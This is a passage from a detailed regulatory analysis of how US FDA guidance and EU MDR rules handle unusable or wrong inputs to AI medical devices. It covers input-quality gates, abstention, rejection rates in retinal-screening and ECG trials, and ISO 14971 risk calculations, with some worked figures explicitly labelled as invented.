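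Validation should also cover the model's robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data" and in conditions of use, as appropriate to the risk. The FDA doesn't specify which changes to test or set a pass mark. An appendix gives the examples of shifted or rotated images, changes in light and random noise, which the FDA expects to be common when an app relies on an ordinary phone camera. These are all changes to the kind of image the model is meant to receive, so a manufacturer could test every one and still not know how its program handles a different kind of image, such as a picture of a knee.

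The draft's most useful passage on input gates, in the same appendix, warns that a gate that discards "low-quality" images may be discarding difficult ones, which makes the device look more accurate than it is. The FDA describes two hypothetical phone apps, A and B, that use the same model to detect a skin disease, but A has a stricter gate. The FDA gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Of 1,000 photographs of diseased skin, 800 are easy, and the model detects the disease in 95% of them. The other 200 are difficult, and it detects the disease in half.

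- If B rejects nothing, it detects 760 easy cases and 100 hard ones, which is 86%.
- If A rejects 150 of the hard photographs, it detects 760 easy cases and 25 of the remaining 50 hard ones. That is 785 out of 850, or 92%.

A appears to be the better app although it detects 75 fewer patients. The FDA recommends reporting the share of images the gate rejects, examining those images, and recalculating accuracy as if the model had got them all wrong. By that measure, A detects 785 out of 1,000, or 78.5%. This worst case is harsh on A because it counts a refusal as a wrong answer, and a patient who sees "please retake the photograph" is much better off than one who wrongly sees "no disease". But without the calculation, a company could improve its reported accuracy by refusing more often, and some patients would never get a result. Refusing inputs that the device should have handled is called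 *over-refusal*.

The cybersecurity section contains the closest thing to a standard test of bad inputs. At a minimum, the FDA wants penetration testing and *fuzz testing*, in which engineers feed the software large numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. It also suggests strict checks that data conform to expected patterns, to stop attackers from deceiving the model with altered inputs. These measures catch broken files, but a completely black image in a correctly formatted file is not malformed. For a language model, nearly any string of text is well formed, including a request to describe pneumonia that isn't there.

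### The FDA's own example

The FDA ends the draft with a fictional 510(k) summary that shows how these recommendations might look in practice. The device screens for "Disease X" in patients over 22 by analysing a ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, from any of four compatible machines. It reports either that the disease is present or that it is not likely, unless the recording fails the quality checks, in which case it gives an error message. The error message is an example of *abstention*, which means withholding a result because the input does not support one, and is the response one would want for a degenerate input.

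The evidence for it is thin. The imaginary company tested its model on 25,000 patients, and the model detected 84% of those with the disease (its sensitivity). The company excluded ECG recordings with corrupt or missing leads (channels), recordings of the wrong length, and recordings from other machines. The summary doesn't include the number of recordings the quality checks reject, how often a bad one gets through, or the worst-case calculation that the FDA recommends a few pages earlier.

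The company also excluded patients with pacemakers, yet the indications for use cover anyone over 22 with a recording from a compatible machine. A pacemaker patient's ECG is therefore within the label but outside the validation data, and it isn't clear whether the quality checks would stop it. The FDA presents the example as an illustration, not a template, so the omission may not mean much. Still, it shows how easily a submission that otherwise describes its inputs carefully can leave a gap between label and evidence.

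### Which duties are binding?

Manufacturers do have binding duties that bear on bad inputs, but most of these are general.

| Source | Binding? | What it means for inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Device statute | Yes | The maker must show substantial equivalence, or safety and effectiveness, for the intended use. Devices that can connect to the internet also need cybersecurity measures. |
| Labelling regulation | Yes | Directions must let the user operate the device safely for its intended purpose. |
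| Quality system regulation | Yes | The maker must manage risks, validate its design and correct faults. |
| Special controls | Yes, for one device type | The FDA can require a particular test, warning or input check. |
| ISO 14971 and AAMI 34971 | No | They give a method for identifying and reducing risks. |
| January 2025 draft guidance | No | It recommends the descriptions and tests discussed above. |

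The quality system regulation governs how a company designs, makes and corrects its devices. Since 2 February 2026, most of its requirements have come from ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in device companies. The FDA regards the old and new requirements as substantially similar overall, but the regulation now uses the term "risk management" instead of "risk analysis". Risk management is broader because it includes controlling the risks and checking that the controls work. ISO 13485 requires a company to document how it manages risk while planning, designing and producing a device, and to use the results when it sets the design requirements, but it does not mention specific bad inputs such as blank images or children's X-rays.

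When the FDA adopted its earlier quality rule in 1996, it said it expected manufacturers to identify hazards in normal and fault conditions, including those caused by user error, and to reduce any unacceptable risk. The draft repeats this passage. A black image after a network failure is a fault condition, and a technician who sends a knee film to the chest program makes a user error, so a manufacturer that considered neither would have trouble defending its analysis. However, the passage comes from the agency's explanation of the 1996 rule, not the rule itself.

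The FDA checks compliance with the quality system regulation mostly through inspections. It generally does not assess compliance when it reviews a 510(k) submission, the route that nearly all AI devices take. The reviewer who decides whether a device may go on sale relies instead on documents such as the *risk management file*. The FDA only recommends including this file, but a company that left it out could expect questions.

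### How a manufacturer analyses a risk

The FDA refers manufacturers to ISO 14971, the international standard on medical device risk management, for the contents of that file. The agency formally recognises the standard, but it is voluntary and ISO 13485 mentions it only in a note, so a US manufacturer may use another method, though few do.

ISO 14971 separates several things that people ordinarily call "a risk". A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as a false report. A *hazardous situation* is one in which a foreseeable sequence of events has exposed someone to the hazard. *Harm* is the injury or damage that may follow, and the FDA notes that this includes the effects of delayed or incorrect treatment. *Risk* combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk in advance, then estimates each risk, compares it with the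 criteria and reduces it where necessary.

The analysis has to cover intended use and *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which the standard defines as use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. The term implies no blame. It covers a nurse who uploads a six-year-old's film to an adults-only program, whether she overlooked the label or had a good reason to depart from it. The rules on intended use contain no such duty, but this one only requires the manufacturer to consider the misuse and control any unacceptable risk. A manufacturer with good results on older children might decide that a warning was enough.

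When a risk is too high, ISO 14971 gives three kinds of control in order of preference:

1. *Inherently safe design* removes the hazard. The program might accept images only from the chest X-ray room, or be unable to produce a report until an image has arrived.
2. *Protective measures* catch the problem when it occurs. An input gate with an error message is one.
3. *Information for safety* warns or trains the user, for example by stating in the labelling that the program is for adults.

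The FDA similarly cautions that disclosing a significant clinical risk may not be an adequate control by itself. The summary in its ECG example names use with unsupported patients or equipment as a cause of wrong results, and lists the controls as validation, software testing, human factors testing and labelling. Of these, however, only labelling has any effect when someone supplies the wrong ECG. The list omits the quality checks, which would be a better control.

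A company can try to stop a foundation model from reporting on a missing image by forbidding it in the model's instructions, or by writing ordinary code that never calls the model without an image. The code ranks higher in the order of preference because it is inherently safe design for that hazard. The instruction is at best a protective measure, and an unreliable one, given how GPT-4 responded to its written rules in Weissman and colleagues' experiment.

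The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, a US standards body, publishes AAMI 34971, a companion to ISO 14971 for machine learning. The FDA recommends an early edition, CR34971, because AI devices can carry new or different risks. The companion keeps the ISO 14971 process and adds questions and examples specific to AI, such as incomplete or biased data and users who trust the output too much. It gives manufacturers a better list of risks to consider but doesn't supply their probabilities.

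### A blank image in the risk file

Suppose the maker of the pneumonia program writes an entry for black images. The figures are invented, but the company could measure a real value for each.

| Part of the entry | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Hazard | A false "no finding" report |
| Sequence of events | A transfer fault turns the image black, the program reports "no finding", and the clinician doesn't notice that the image is blank |
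| Hazardous situation | A patient with pneumonia has a report that appears to rule it out |
| Harm | Treatment starts late and the patient gets sicker |
| Control | An input gate that stops 95% of blank images |

Blank images arrive in 1 of every 2,000 studies, so a million studies include 500 of them. The program reports "no finding" for 90%, which leaves 450. Clinicians fail to notice the problem in 20% of those, or 90 studies. If 10% of the patients have pneumonia, the result is 9 missed cases per million studies:

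1,000,000 × 1/2,000 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 9

With the gate, 25 of the 500 blank images reach the program, and the same calculation gives 0.45 missed cases per million. A missed case is a hazardous situation but not yet a harm, because some patients will recover or get a diagnosis another way. The company would therefore multiply this rate by the probability that the delay injures the patient, then compare the resulting risk with its criteria.

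The gate can also reject good films. If it wrongly stops 1 in 1,000 of them, it will reject about 1,000 good films per million studies, roughly twice the 475 blanks it correctly stops. That may be acceptable if it prevents eight or nine missed cases, especially if a radiologist can read the rejected films without the program. It would be harder to justify if each rejection meant calling the patient back for another X-ray.

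The multiplication is valid only if each percentage applies to the cases left over from the previous step. If blank images come mostly from portable machines in intensive care, where perhaps 30% of patients have pneumonia, the first answer rises from 9 to 27. The gate may also miss the same images that people miss, such as a nearly black film with a faint outline of ribs. If clinicians overlooked 60% of the images that got past the gate, 1.35 cases would be missed instead of 0.45. The 20% figure is especially doubtful because the FDA warns that users are less likely to notice changes in a device's performance when the process is highly automated.

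A maker can still investigate all of these doubts for the pneumonia program, but not for a device that accepts any image with any typed request.

| Number in the example | Pneumonia program | Device with open-ended inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2,000 studies is blank | Count blanks in hospital archives | Blanks are countable, but the rate of other bad inputs depends on what people choose to type and upload |
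| 90% get "no finding" | Run a few hundred blanks through the program | The answer may change with the wording of the request or a new version of the model |
| 20% go unnoticed | Test it with radiologists | It depends on who is reading and how convincing the text is |
| 10% of patients have the disease | Use records for the labelled patient group | There is no single disease or patient group |
| The gate stops 95% | Test it on known blanks | The maker can measure this only for the kinds of bad input it has thought of |

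A foundation model's maker could still complete the row for blank images if it fixed the request, the users and the model version. But it can't calculate the overall risk, which is the sum of such entries over every kind of bad input, because nobody can list every kind for an open-ended device. The list would have to include a missing attachment, another patient's blood results and a question about a fracture that doesn't exist, each in endless phrasings. A narrow program can also receive an unlimited variety of pictures, as Yi and colleagues showed with flowers and cars, but it has one kind of input and a short list of outputs. Its maker can therefore use a broad sample to get a usable estimate of how often anything other than a chest film produces "no finding".

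Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer that can't estimate the probability of a harm must still list the possible consequences and use them to judge and control the risk. For a device that might overlook a collapsed lung, this should push the manufacturer towards an inherently safe design, most obviously one that accepts fewer kinds of input. A company that removes the text box and sends the model one image with one fixed instruction can again measure most of the figures in the table, but it gives up much of the flexibility that made a foundation model attractive.

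### Is abstention compulsory?

No general rule in US device law requires a device to withhold an output when it receives a bad input. The FDA asks manufacturers to describe and justify any input checks they have, so a company without checks has nothing to describe. In the fictional 510(k) summary, the listed outputs of the predicate, an older device used for comparison, don't include an error message. In its comparison, the FDA calls the two devices' outputs similar and doesn't mention this difference.

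Any general duty to abstain is indirect. If the risk file shows that blank images pose an unacceptable risk, the manufacturer has to reduce it, and the easiest way is usually to have the model refuse them. The manufacturer could instead fix the faulty connection that produces the blanks, or argue that radiologists always open the image before reading the report. The company may choose any of these, provided it can defend its reasoning.

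There is a sensible case for this approach, because a universal rule would need a definition of an invalid input that suited every device, and the child's film shows how hard that would be to write. A rule for black images would be much easier to write. Refusing them loses no valid results, and hardly anyone would be burdened by a rule that a device must not interpret an image it has not received. The FDA could recommend such a rule in its final guidance. To make it binding without a new regulation for all devices, the FDA would have to use special controls, one device type at a time.

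## How do authorised devices reject unusable inputs?

Many manufacturers design their devices to withhold a result when an input is unusable, even though no general US rule requires it. The best-documented case is IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which screens people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The FDA granted its De Novo request in April 2018, making it the first AI system that the agency allowed to give a diagnostic result without a clinician also interpreting the image. Because nobody at the clinic has to look at the photographs, the software has to detect the unusable ones.

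### Taking the photographs again

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that checks image quality before it looks for disease. A clinic employee takes two photographs of each of the patient's retinas and sends them to the company's server. An image-quality algorithm checks whether the photographs show the right area of the retina and whether their focus, colour balance and exposure are good enough, before a diagnostic algorithm looks for signs of disease such as small haemorrhages. If the photographs fail the check, the employee learns within seconds whether the problem was the field of view or the image quality, while the patient is still there.

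In the trial, the staff followed a fixed procedure:

1. Take four photographs and submit them.
2. If the software rejects them, try again, up to three attempts in all.
3. If the third attempt fails, widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and make up to three more attempts.
4. If those fail too, record "insufficient quality" as the final result.

Of the patients who got a result, 64.7% needed only one set of photographs. Another 11.7% needed one or two retakes, and the remaining 23.6% needed the eye drops. If the clinics had stopped after the first attempt, more than a third of these patients would have left without a result.

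The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care clinics in 2017. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. This made the trial a fair test of the software's image-quality check, because experts would have taken few unusable photographs. Professional photographers then took wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same patients with a different camera, and three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the software's results. IDx, the manufacturer, funded the trial and employed its lead author.

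Of the 892 patients who completed the IDx-DR trial, 40 had no full grade from the reading centre. The software gave no result for 33 of the other 852 (3.9%), and 10 of those 33 had more than mild retinopathy. Among the 819 who did get a result, the software detected the disease in 173 of the 198 patients who had it (87.4%) and correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5%). The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in the consultancy Innolitics' database as *IDx-DR* (2018), gives the number of patients without a result as 38 in one place and 33 in another, but only 33 fits the other totals.

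A smaller study in the same summary tested the system's consistency. Operators photographed 24 patients ten times each, using two cameras. The software rejected five image sets, all from one patient, and accepted that patient's other five. Rejection of a borderline eye can therefore depend on the particular photograph, which is a good reason to allow retakes.

A manufacturer can also sell an input check as a separate product. In December 2020, the FDA cleared a program that checks the quality of retinal photographs from four camera models, according to Innolitics' *Image Quality Analyzer (IQA)* (2020). The program's indications for use list only importing, displaying and managing images.

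### Inconclusive heart recordings

Apple's ECG app, which also received a De Novo grant in 2018, works without a trained operator. The wearer holds a finger on the crown of an Apple Watch for 30 seconds. The app then classifies the recording as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke) or inconclusive.

The FDA's summary on Innolitics shows that "inconclusive" covered two different problems. Some recordings were too noisy to read. Others were clear but showed something the algorithm could not classify, such as a heart rate below 50 or above 120, or a different kind of irregular rhythm. Someone with a noisy recording can sit still and try again, but someone whose clear recording shows a heart rate of 150 may need a doctor more than another recording. The app gave both results the same title but different messages. The message for unclassifiable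 recordings advised users to talk to a doctor if the result kept recurring or they felt unwell, while the message for noisy recordings mentioned only a poor reading.

The second version of Apple's ECG app, which the FDA cleared in 2020, labelled noisy recordings separately as "Poor Recording". It also classified recordings with heart rates up to 150 beats per minute (Innolitics, *ECG App*, 2020). Apple had extended what the algorithm could classify and tested it on the wider range, so the app could classify some inputs on which it had previously abstained.

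### Counting the rejected patients

The worst-case calculation in the FDA's draft guidance counts every rejected input as an error, but a manufacturer can also count rejected patients in other ways. Suppose 1,000 people attend a screening clinic and 100 of them have the disease. The gate rejects 50 people, 10 of them diseased, and the program detects 81 of the 90 diseased people who remain. Its sensitivity could be any of these:

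- 81/90 = 90%, if the company drops the rejected patients from the calculation.
- 81/100 = 81%, if it counts the 10 rejected diseased patients as missed.
- (81 + 10)/100 = 91%, if the clinic refers everyone the gate rejects to a specialist, and the company counts those 10 as found.

The 90% measures how well the program reads the photographs it accepts, and the 81% is the share of diseased people it identifies by itself. The 91% is the share who should reach a specialist if they all keep the appointment.

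Referral also produces false alarms, because the 40 healthy people whose photographs failed will go to the specialist too. If the program correctly passes 774 of the 860 healthy people it can grade, its specificity is 90% when rejections are excluded, but 86% (774/900) when those 40 count as false alarms. Under the referral method, a gate that rejected everybody would have 100% sensitivity and zero specificity.

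For IDx-DR, the FDA accepted the first method. The main sensitivity and specificity figures cover only patients with a valid result from both the software and the reading centre. The summary separately reports an *imageability* of 96.1%, which is the share of patients with a reading-centre grade for whom the software also produced a result. The labelling directs clinics to immediately retest a patient without a result or refer them to an eye specialist. Abràmoff and colleagues also give a worst-case sensitivity of 80.7%, but that calculation concerns the 40 patients without a full reading-centre grade, not the 33 whom the software rejected.

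The choice of method matters most when a device rejects many inputs. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) reports on the use of IDx-DR, without dilating eye drops, on 1,716 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Staff could not photograph 98 patients and got incomplete sets of images for 35, and the software rejected the images of another 438, so a third of the patients had no result. That third included 130 of the 313 patients with more than mild retinopathy.

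The table applies the three methods to the published counts. The German row treats missing photographs as rejections.

| Sensitivity | Rejections dropped | Counted as missed | All referred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented example | 90% | 81% | 91% |
| IDx-DR, US trial | 87.4% | 83.2% | 88.0% |
| Apple ECG app, 2018 trial | 98.3% | 85.2% | 98.6% |
| IDx-DR, German hospital | 90.2% | 52.7% | 94.2% |

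In the German hospital, the same software and the same patients can give a sensitivity of 53% or 94%. To reach 94%, the clinic would have had to send 900 of the 1,716 patients to an ophthalmologist, 571 of them only because they had no result. The screening would still have spared nearly half the patients a specialist examination, and it would have missed 18 people with more than mild retinopathy.

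The method could also have affected how the two US trials' results compared with their targets. IDx-DR's sensitivity target was 85%, which it would have missed at 83.2%, although the trial would probably still have ruled out 75%, the floor used in its statistical test. Apple's target was 90%, and its protocol specified in advance that only classifiable recordings would count. The FDA published the 85.2% figure for Apple in its summary, so a careful reader can see the difference. The summary for the 2020 version gives a sensitivity of 98.5% for classifiable recordings but no figure that includes unclassifiable ones.

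Rejections often aren't random, so an accuracy figure that covers only accepted inputs can miss that a device rejects more inputs from one group. In Apple's trial, the app could not read 10.8% of recordings from people with atrial fibrillation, against 6.8% from people with a normal rhythm. In the IDx-DR trial, 73 patients lacked a result from either the software or the reading centre. Nearly half of them had clouded lenses or lenses that nobody could grade, compared with a tenth of the other patients. Black patients made up 46.6% of the 73 and 28.2% of the rest. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but a simple comparison of those two shares suggests that chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

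### What the special controls require

The special controls for retinal diagnostic software, the device type that the FDA created for IDx-DR, are in section 886.1100 of eCFR's *Title 21*, the online edition of the regulations. Several concern inputs:

- The company must document the effect of camera hardware on performance, with "associated minimum specifications".
- Clinical testing must cover "anticipated conditions of use" and measure how much results vary with the user and the camera.
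- The company must provide "a training program with instructions on how to acquire and process quality images".
- The labelling must explain how to obtain good images, and must include "warnings regarding image acquisition factors that affect image quality".

None of these controls requires an image-quality algorithm. The FDA lists operators' failure to provide adequate images as a risk, and the measures against it are labelling, training and user testing. A competitor could in theory rely on well-trained staff and a warning, but a reviewer comparing its product with IDx-DR would probably ask how it handles blurred photographs.

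The equivalent rule for consumer ECG software, 21 CFR 870.2345, requires clinical testing to show that the device can obtain an ECG "of sufficient quality for display and analysis". It also requires user testing to show that people understand the output and know when to seek medical care. The user testing is useful for abstention, because an "inconclusive" result does little good if the wearer takes it to mean "nothing wrong". The labelling must also describe situations where the device may perform below the expected level. Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2345* lists nine devices under this rule, all subject to the conditions that the FDA set for Apple's app.

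The FDA came closer to requiring devices to reject unusable inputs in its rule for software that finds irregular heart rhythms using a watch's photoplethysmograph, a sensor that measures the pulse with light. Testing must demonstrate "the ability of the device to detect adequate photoplethysmograph signal quality", according to the text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. A manufacturer can't meet that condition with a warning, because the device itself has to detect a usable signal. However, the rule doesn't specify what the device must do with a bad one. At the other extreme, the special controls for software that measures iron in the liver require the labelling to include "instructions for acceptance testing of images prior to processing", according to the eCFR, which can leave the checking to the user.

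Delivery Date AI, which the FDA authorised on 11 February 2026, estimates from ultrasound images when a pregnant woman will give birth. It relies mainly on disclosure. The special controls in Innolitics' *Delivery Date AI* (2026) require the labelling to describe the device's inputs and outputs, the compatible imaging hardware and the imaging protocols. The labelling must also describe situations in which the device may fail, and the FDA's examples include poor image quality. The software's user interface must also show these limitations, so a clinician who never opens the manual should still see them. The manufacturer must monitor the device's performance after sale and tell users about it.

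These controls don't require the software to reject a poor image. They also leave the clinician to decide whether a patient is in scope, which can be difficult. The indications cover single pregnancies from 14 weeks to just under 37 weeks, in women who have no reliable due date. Many of these women need the software because the stage of their pregnancy is uncertain, so the clinician has to confirm that they are within the range by other signs, such as the height of the uterus or a detectable fetal heartbeat. An on-screen warning can only remind the clinician of the range.

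### The cost of a strict gate

Google's retinal screening system in Thailand was an early example of how frequent rejections affect a clinic. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics and found that local conditions affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. A later review, Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, reports that between 8% and 39% of images were rejected in Thai screening, and mentions poor lighting, weak internet connections and disrupted workflow. A device should reject a photograph that is too dim, but if the room is always dim, it will reject many, and retaking them under the same light may not help.

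The Thai national programme then tested the technology on 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that the programme referred 31.5% of patients because of ungradable images, signs of disease or poor eyesight. A retina specialist also reviewed every image as a safeguard. This approach is safe for patients whose images are rejected, but it saves specialists less work than IDx-DR's autonomous design.

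Rejections have remained common in some later deployments. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* reports that IDx-DR rejected 209 of 1,350 patients (15.5%) in routine use between 2021 and 2023, and excludes them from its accuracy figures. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) studied 875 patients at the same hospital as Poschkamp and colleagues, over a shorter period. The software rejected 26.1% of them, and staff could not obtain images from another 10.5%. The study did not allow eye drops or retakes after a rejection, the steps that had kept the US trial's figure below 4%. Its patients were also in hospital for their diabetes, and were probably harder to photograph than people at a primary care clinic.

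In the German data, the software could analyse only 32% of patients whose pupils were narrower than 3 millimetres. It rejected about 60% of those with a documented cataract that obscured the view of the retina. Rejections also fell with practice. A medical student's rejection rate fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months. A one-off training course might therefore satisfy the special control without keeping a clinic's operators in practice.

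A manufacturer could reduce rejections by making the quality check less strict, but the software would then grade more unusable images. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that in an Indian public health programme, a specialist judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, while the software rejected only four. Of the 50 eyes, 21 had cataracts, but none of the four did. The software therefore graded at least 46 eyes that the specialist considered ungradable.

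RetCAD, the other program that Poschkamp and colleagues tested, gives each image a quality score from 0 to 100. If the score is below 25, it marks the image as unanalysable and suggests referral, but still reports a disease score. The clinic keeps some information that it would lose if the program rejected the image outright, but a hurried user might read the disease score and ignore the flag. The cut-off may also be too low. In a sample of 260 eyes, the images that an ophthalmologist called uninterpretable had an average quality score of about 32, which is above the cut-off.

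### Why these gates work

Checking image quality is a fairly narrow task for IDx-DR. In the United States, the software is authorised for one camera model, whose photographs tend to go wrong in a few familiar ways, such as poor focus or bad exposure. It is also used only to detect more than mild retinopathy, so the company could define a good photograph as one that lets the algorithm rule that condition in or out. People can check whether a photograph meets that standard. In Hunfeld and colleagues' study, ophthalmologists and the software disagreed about whether an image was usable in about 8% of cases. In 5.1% of cases, the software rejected an image that the ophthalmologists could read, which is a direct measure of over-refusal.

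Abstention is also fairly safe in this setting, because the patient can have another photograph within minutes or see an eye specialist later, and retinopathy usually progresses slowly. An inconclusive result is safe only if the person who receives it can get help another way, so the Apple Watch labelling states that the app can't detect a heart attack and directs users with chest pain to call emergency services.

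IDx-DR's image quality checks cover only part of its label. The device is for adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, but the checks described in the trial paper assess the photographs, not the patient's age or history. A sharp photograph of a child's retina could pass all of them. The labelling also tells users not to submit images of "other tissues or objects other than the retina". The check on retinal area might well stop such an image, but the FDA's summary reports no test of this.

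A foundation model that accepts retinal photographs and typed questions would need a quality check that takes the question into account. A photograph too blurred to show small haemorrhages may still show clearly whether it is the left eye or the right. The maker of IDx-DR could set one quality threshold because it knew in advance what the software would have to find.

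## What does European law require when inputs are wrong?

European rules restrict manufacturers more than US rules, which leave them fairly free to decide whether a warning, a more reliable network or an attentive radiologist is enough protection against a black image. Annex I of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the MDR, lists the safety and performance requirements that every medical device must meet. Several of these requirements apply to bad inputs, though none mentions them by name. A second law, the AI Act, has explicit rules about input data, but they won't cover medical devices until August 2028, and EU lawmakers are still arguing over whether they should apply to devices directly.

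### Reducing risk "as far as possible"

Section 3 of Annex I requires every manufacturer to run a risk management system throughout the device's life. The steps resemble those of ISO 14971 but are legally binding. The manufacturer must eliminate or control the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use.

Section 4 also makes ISO 14971's order of risk controls binding. The manufacturer must reduce risks as far as possible through safe design before it turns to protective measures or warnings, even if a warning would be cheaper.

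Section 2 limits "as far as possible" to risk reductions that don't worsen the balance of benefit and risk. Taken literally, the phrase would require manufacturers to keep reducing risk indefinitely. In the invented risk file for black images, an input gate cut missed pneumonia cases from 9 to 0.45 per million studies. Under ISO 14971 alone, the company could have decided in advance that 9 was acceptable and left the gate out, but the MDR would require it to explain that omission.

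Suppose the company could add a second, stricter gate that stops 80% of the remaining blanks but also rejects 2% of good films. Per million studies, it would prevent about 0.36 more missed cases but reject 20,000 good films, about 2,000 of them from patients with pneumonia. If the program would have caught 1% of those pneumonia cases when the radiologist did not, the second gate would cause 20 missed cases while preventing less than one, so the MDR would not require it.

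A child's X-ray is a different case because the MDR's benefit-risk determination covers benefits and risks when the device is used for its intended purpose. If a program is intended only for adults, the benefit it might have had for a ten-year-old doesn't obviously count, but the risk of misuse still counts against the device. The MDR thus gives the manufacturer a reason to refuse children's X-rays even if its program reads many of them well, as Lunit's did. An age check would be easy to add, since X-ray files usually carry the patient's date of birth. A manufacturer that wanted to accept children's X-rays could test the program on children and extend its intended purpose, which the law probably ought to encourage.

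Other parts of Annex I deal with particular causes of bad inputs:

- **Section 5** covers use error. The manufacturer must reduce risks that come from the device's ergonomics and surroundings, and consider what its users know. If staff choose between chest and knee programs from a menu of near-identical codes, the menu is partly the manufacturer's problem.
- **Section 14** covers the software's IT environment. The manufacturer must remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risks of a bad interaction between the two, such as an archive that sends the report request but loses the image.
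- **Section 17** requires software to be repeatable and reliable, and to perform in line with its intended use. The manufacturer must also state the minimum hardware, network and security it needs.
- **Section 23** requires instructions that identify the patient group, the intended users and the limitations of use. The manufacturer must disclose the risks that remain after it has applied its other controls.

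Repeatability is hard to achieve with a language model, which can give two different reports on the same film. A manufacturer can reduce this variation by fixing the model version and removing randomness from its settings, but it can't easily prevent a doctor's wording from changing the report.

The provision closest to a duty to abstain is in Section 22, which covers devices for lay people. Where appropriate, the MDR requires such a device to include a procedure that warns the user if it has failed to provide a valid result. A home ECG that can't read a noisy recording must warn the user. The same rule would apply to a patient-facing chatbot that qualified as a device, but the chatbot would first have to detect that its result was invalid, which a model fails to do when it writes a report without an image.

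### Fault, use error or normal use?

The duty that applies, of these, depends on what kind of event a bad input is. Section 17 requires appropriate means to eliminate or reduce the risks that result from a "single fault condition", but the MDR doesn't define the term. MedTech Intelligence, a trade publication, describes single faults as unpredictable failures that can occur anywhere in a device's control circuit, including its software. Under IEC 60601-1, the international standard for electrical medical equipment, a single abnormal condition also counts. A black image after a network failure could fit that wider meaning, though the network belongs to the hospital and isn't part of the device.

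The table gives the most natural reading of each input, in most cases with some room for argument.

| Input | Kind of event | Main duty in Annex I |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Underexposed adult film | Normal use | Perform as claimed, within stated limits of accuracy |
| Child's film, sent knowingly | Foreseeable misuse | Estimate the risk and control it |
| Misfiled knee film | Use error | Design for the users and their surroundings |
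| Black image after a network failure | Fault, or a problem in the IT environment | Reduce the consequences as far as possible |
| Request to describe pneumonia on a clear film | Probably normal use | Perform as claimed |

The difference between normal use and everything else matters most to a manufacturer because it affects the device's reported performance. If a hospital's portable machines regularly produce dim films, and the label covers adult chest films without setting an image standard, then errors on dim films occur in normal use and belong in the accuracy figures. If the company can call those films misuse, the errors move to the risk file, where it may be able to argue that a gate or a warning is enough. Manufacturers therefore have an incentive to define normal use narrowly. The definition can also affect whether a company has to report an incident after sale.

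Asking a question with a false premise is difficult to classify as misuse. A doctor who asks a foundation model to describe the pneumonia on a clear X-ray is an intended user submitting an in-scope image. The manufacturer could instruct users not to ask about findings that aren't there, but the doctor is using the device to learn what is there. A wrong answer to such a question looks like a performance failure.

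The word "single" is also hard to apply. Engineers often design equipment to stay safe after one fault because they assume that two independent faults will rarely coincide. A gate that stops 95% of blank images is performing as designed when it lets through the other 5%. Even if a company counts a blank image as one fault, the gate's miss is therefore not a second, and the company still has to account for the images that get through.

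### The risk class and the notified body

The device's class determines how closely anyone examines the manufacturer's reasoning. The MDR has four classes, from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III, and Rule 11 of Annex VIII sets the class of most diagnostic software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in Class IIa, unless those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention (Class IIb), or death or an irreversible deterioration in health (Class III). Software for monitoring the body is in Class IIa or IIb, and all other software is in Class I.

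Class I software normally needs no review by a notified body. A notified body reviews the technical documentation of every Class III device, but of only a sample of Class IIa and IIb devices.

The main guidance on Rule 11 is *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), usually called MDCG 2019-11. It was issued by the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which consists of representatives of all the member states. The guidance is not legally binding. It defines software as instructions that process input data and create output data, and input can include typed text and speech as well as medical images. It gives software that analyses images to guide treatment of acute stroke as an example of a Class III device.

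The group revised the guidance in June 2025. The consultancy OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026) reports that the revision clarified intended purpose, Rule 11 and modular software, and that a product's class still depends almost entirely on what the manufacturer claims it does, not on how it works. A language model and a simple scoring formula with the same claim are therefore in the same class. The pneumonia program doesn't move to Class III when a nurse uploads a brain scan, however confident its output is.

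A manufacturer that claimed its model could interpret any medical image would probably have to put the whole product in Class III. When several rules or sub-rules fit a device's intended purpose, the MDR applies the strictest, and "any medical image" includes the brain scan of a stroke patient. This gives companies a good reason to claim less. But Rule 11 has no test for how many kinds of input a device accepts, so a company that makes a narrow claim can stay in a lower class even if its product doesn't restrict what users upload.

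The questionnaire *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024) asks manufacturers to specify the input data their device needs and to determine how the device should react to data outside that specification, such as incomplete records or data in the wrong format. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, and the alliance of German notified bodies jointly adopted it in November 2024.

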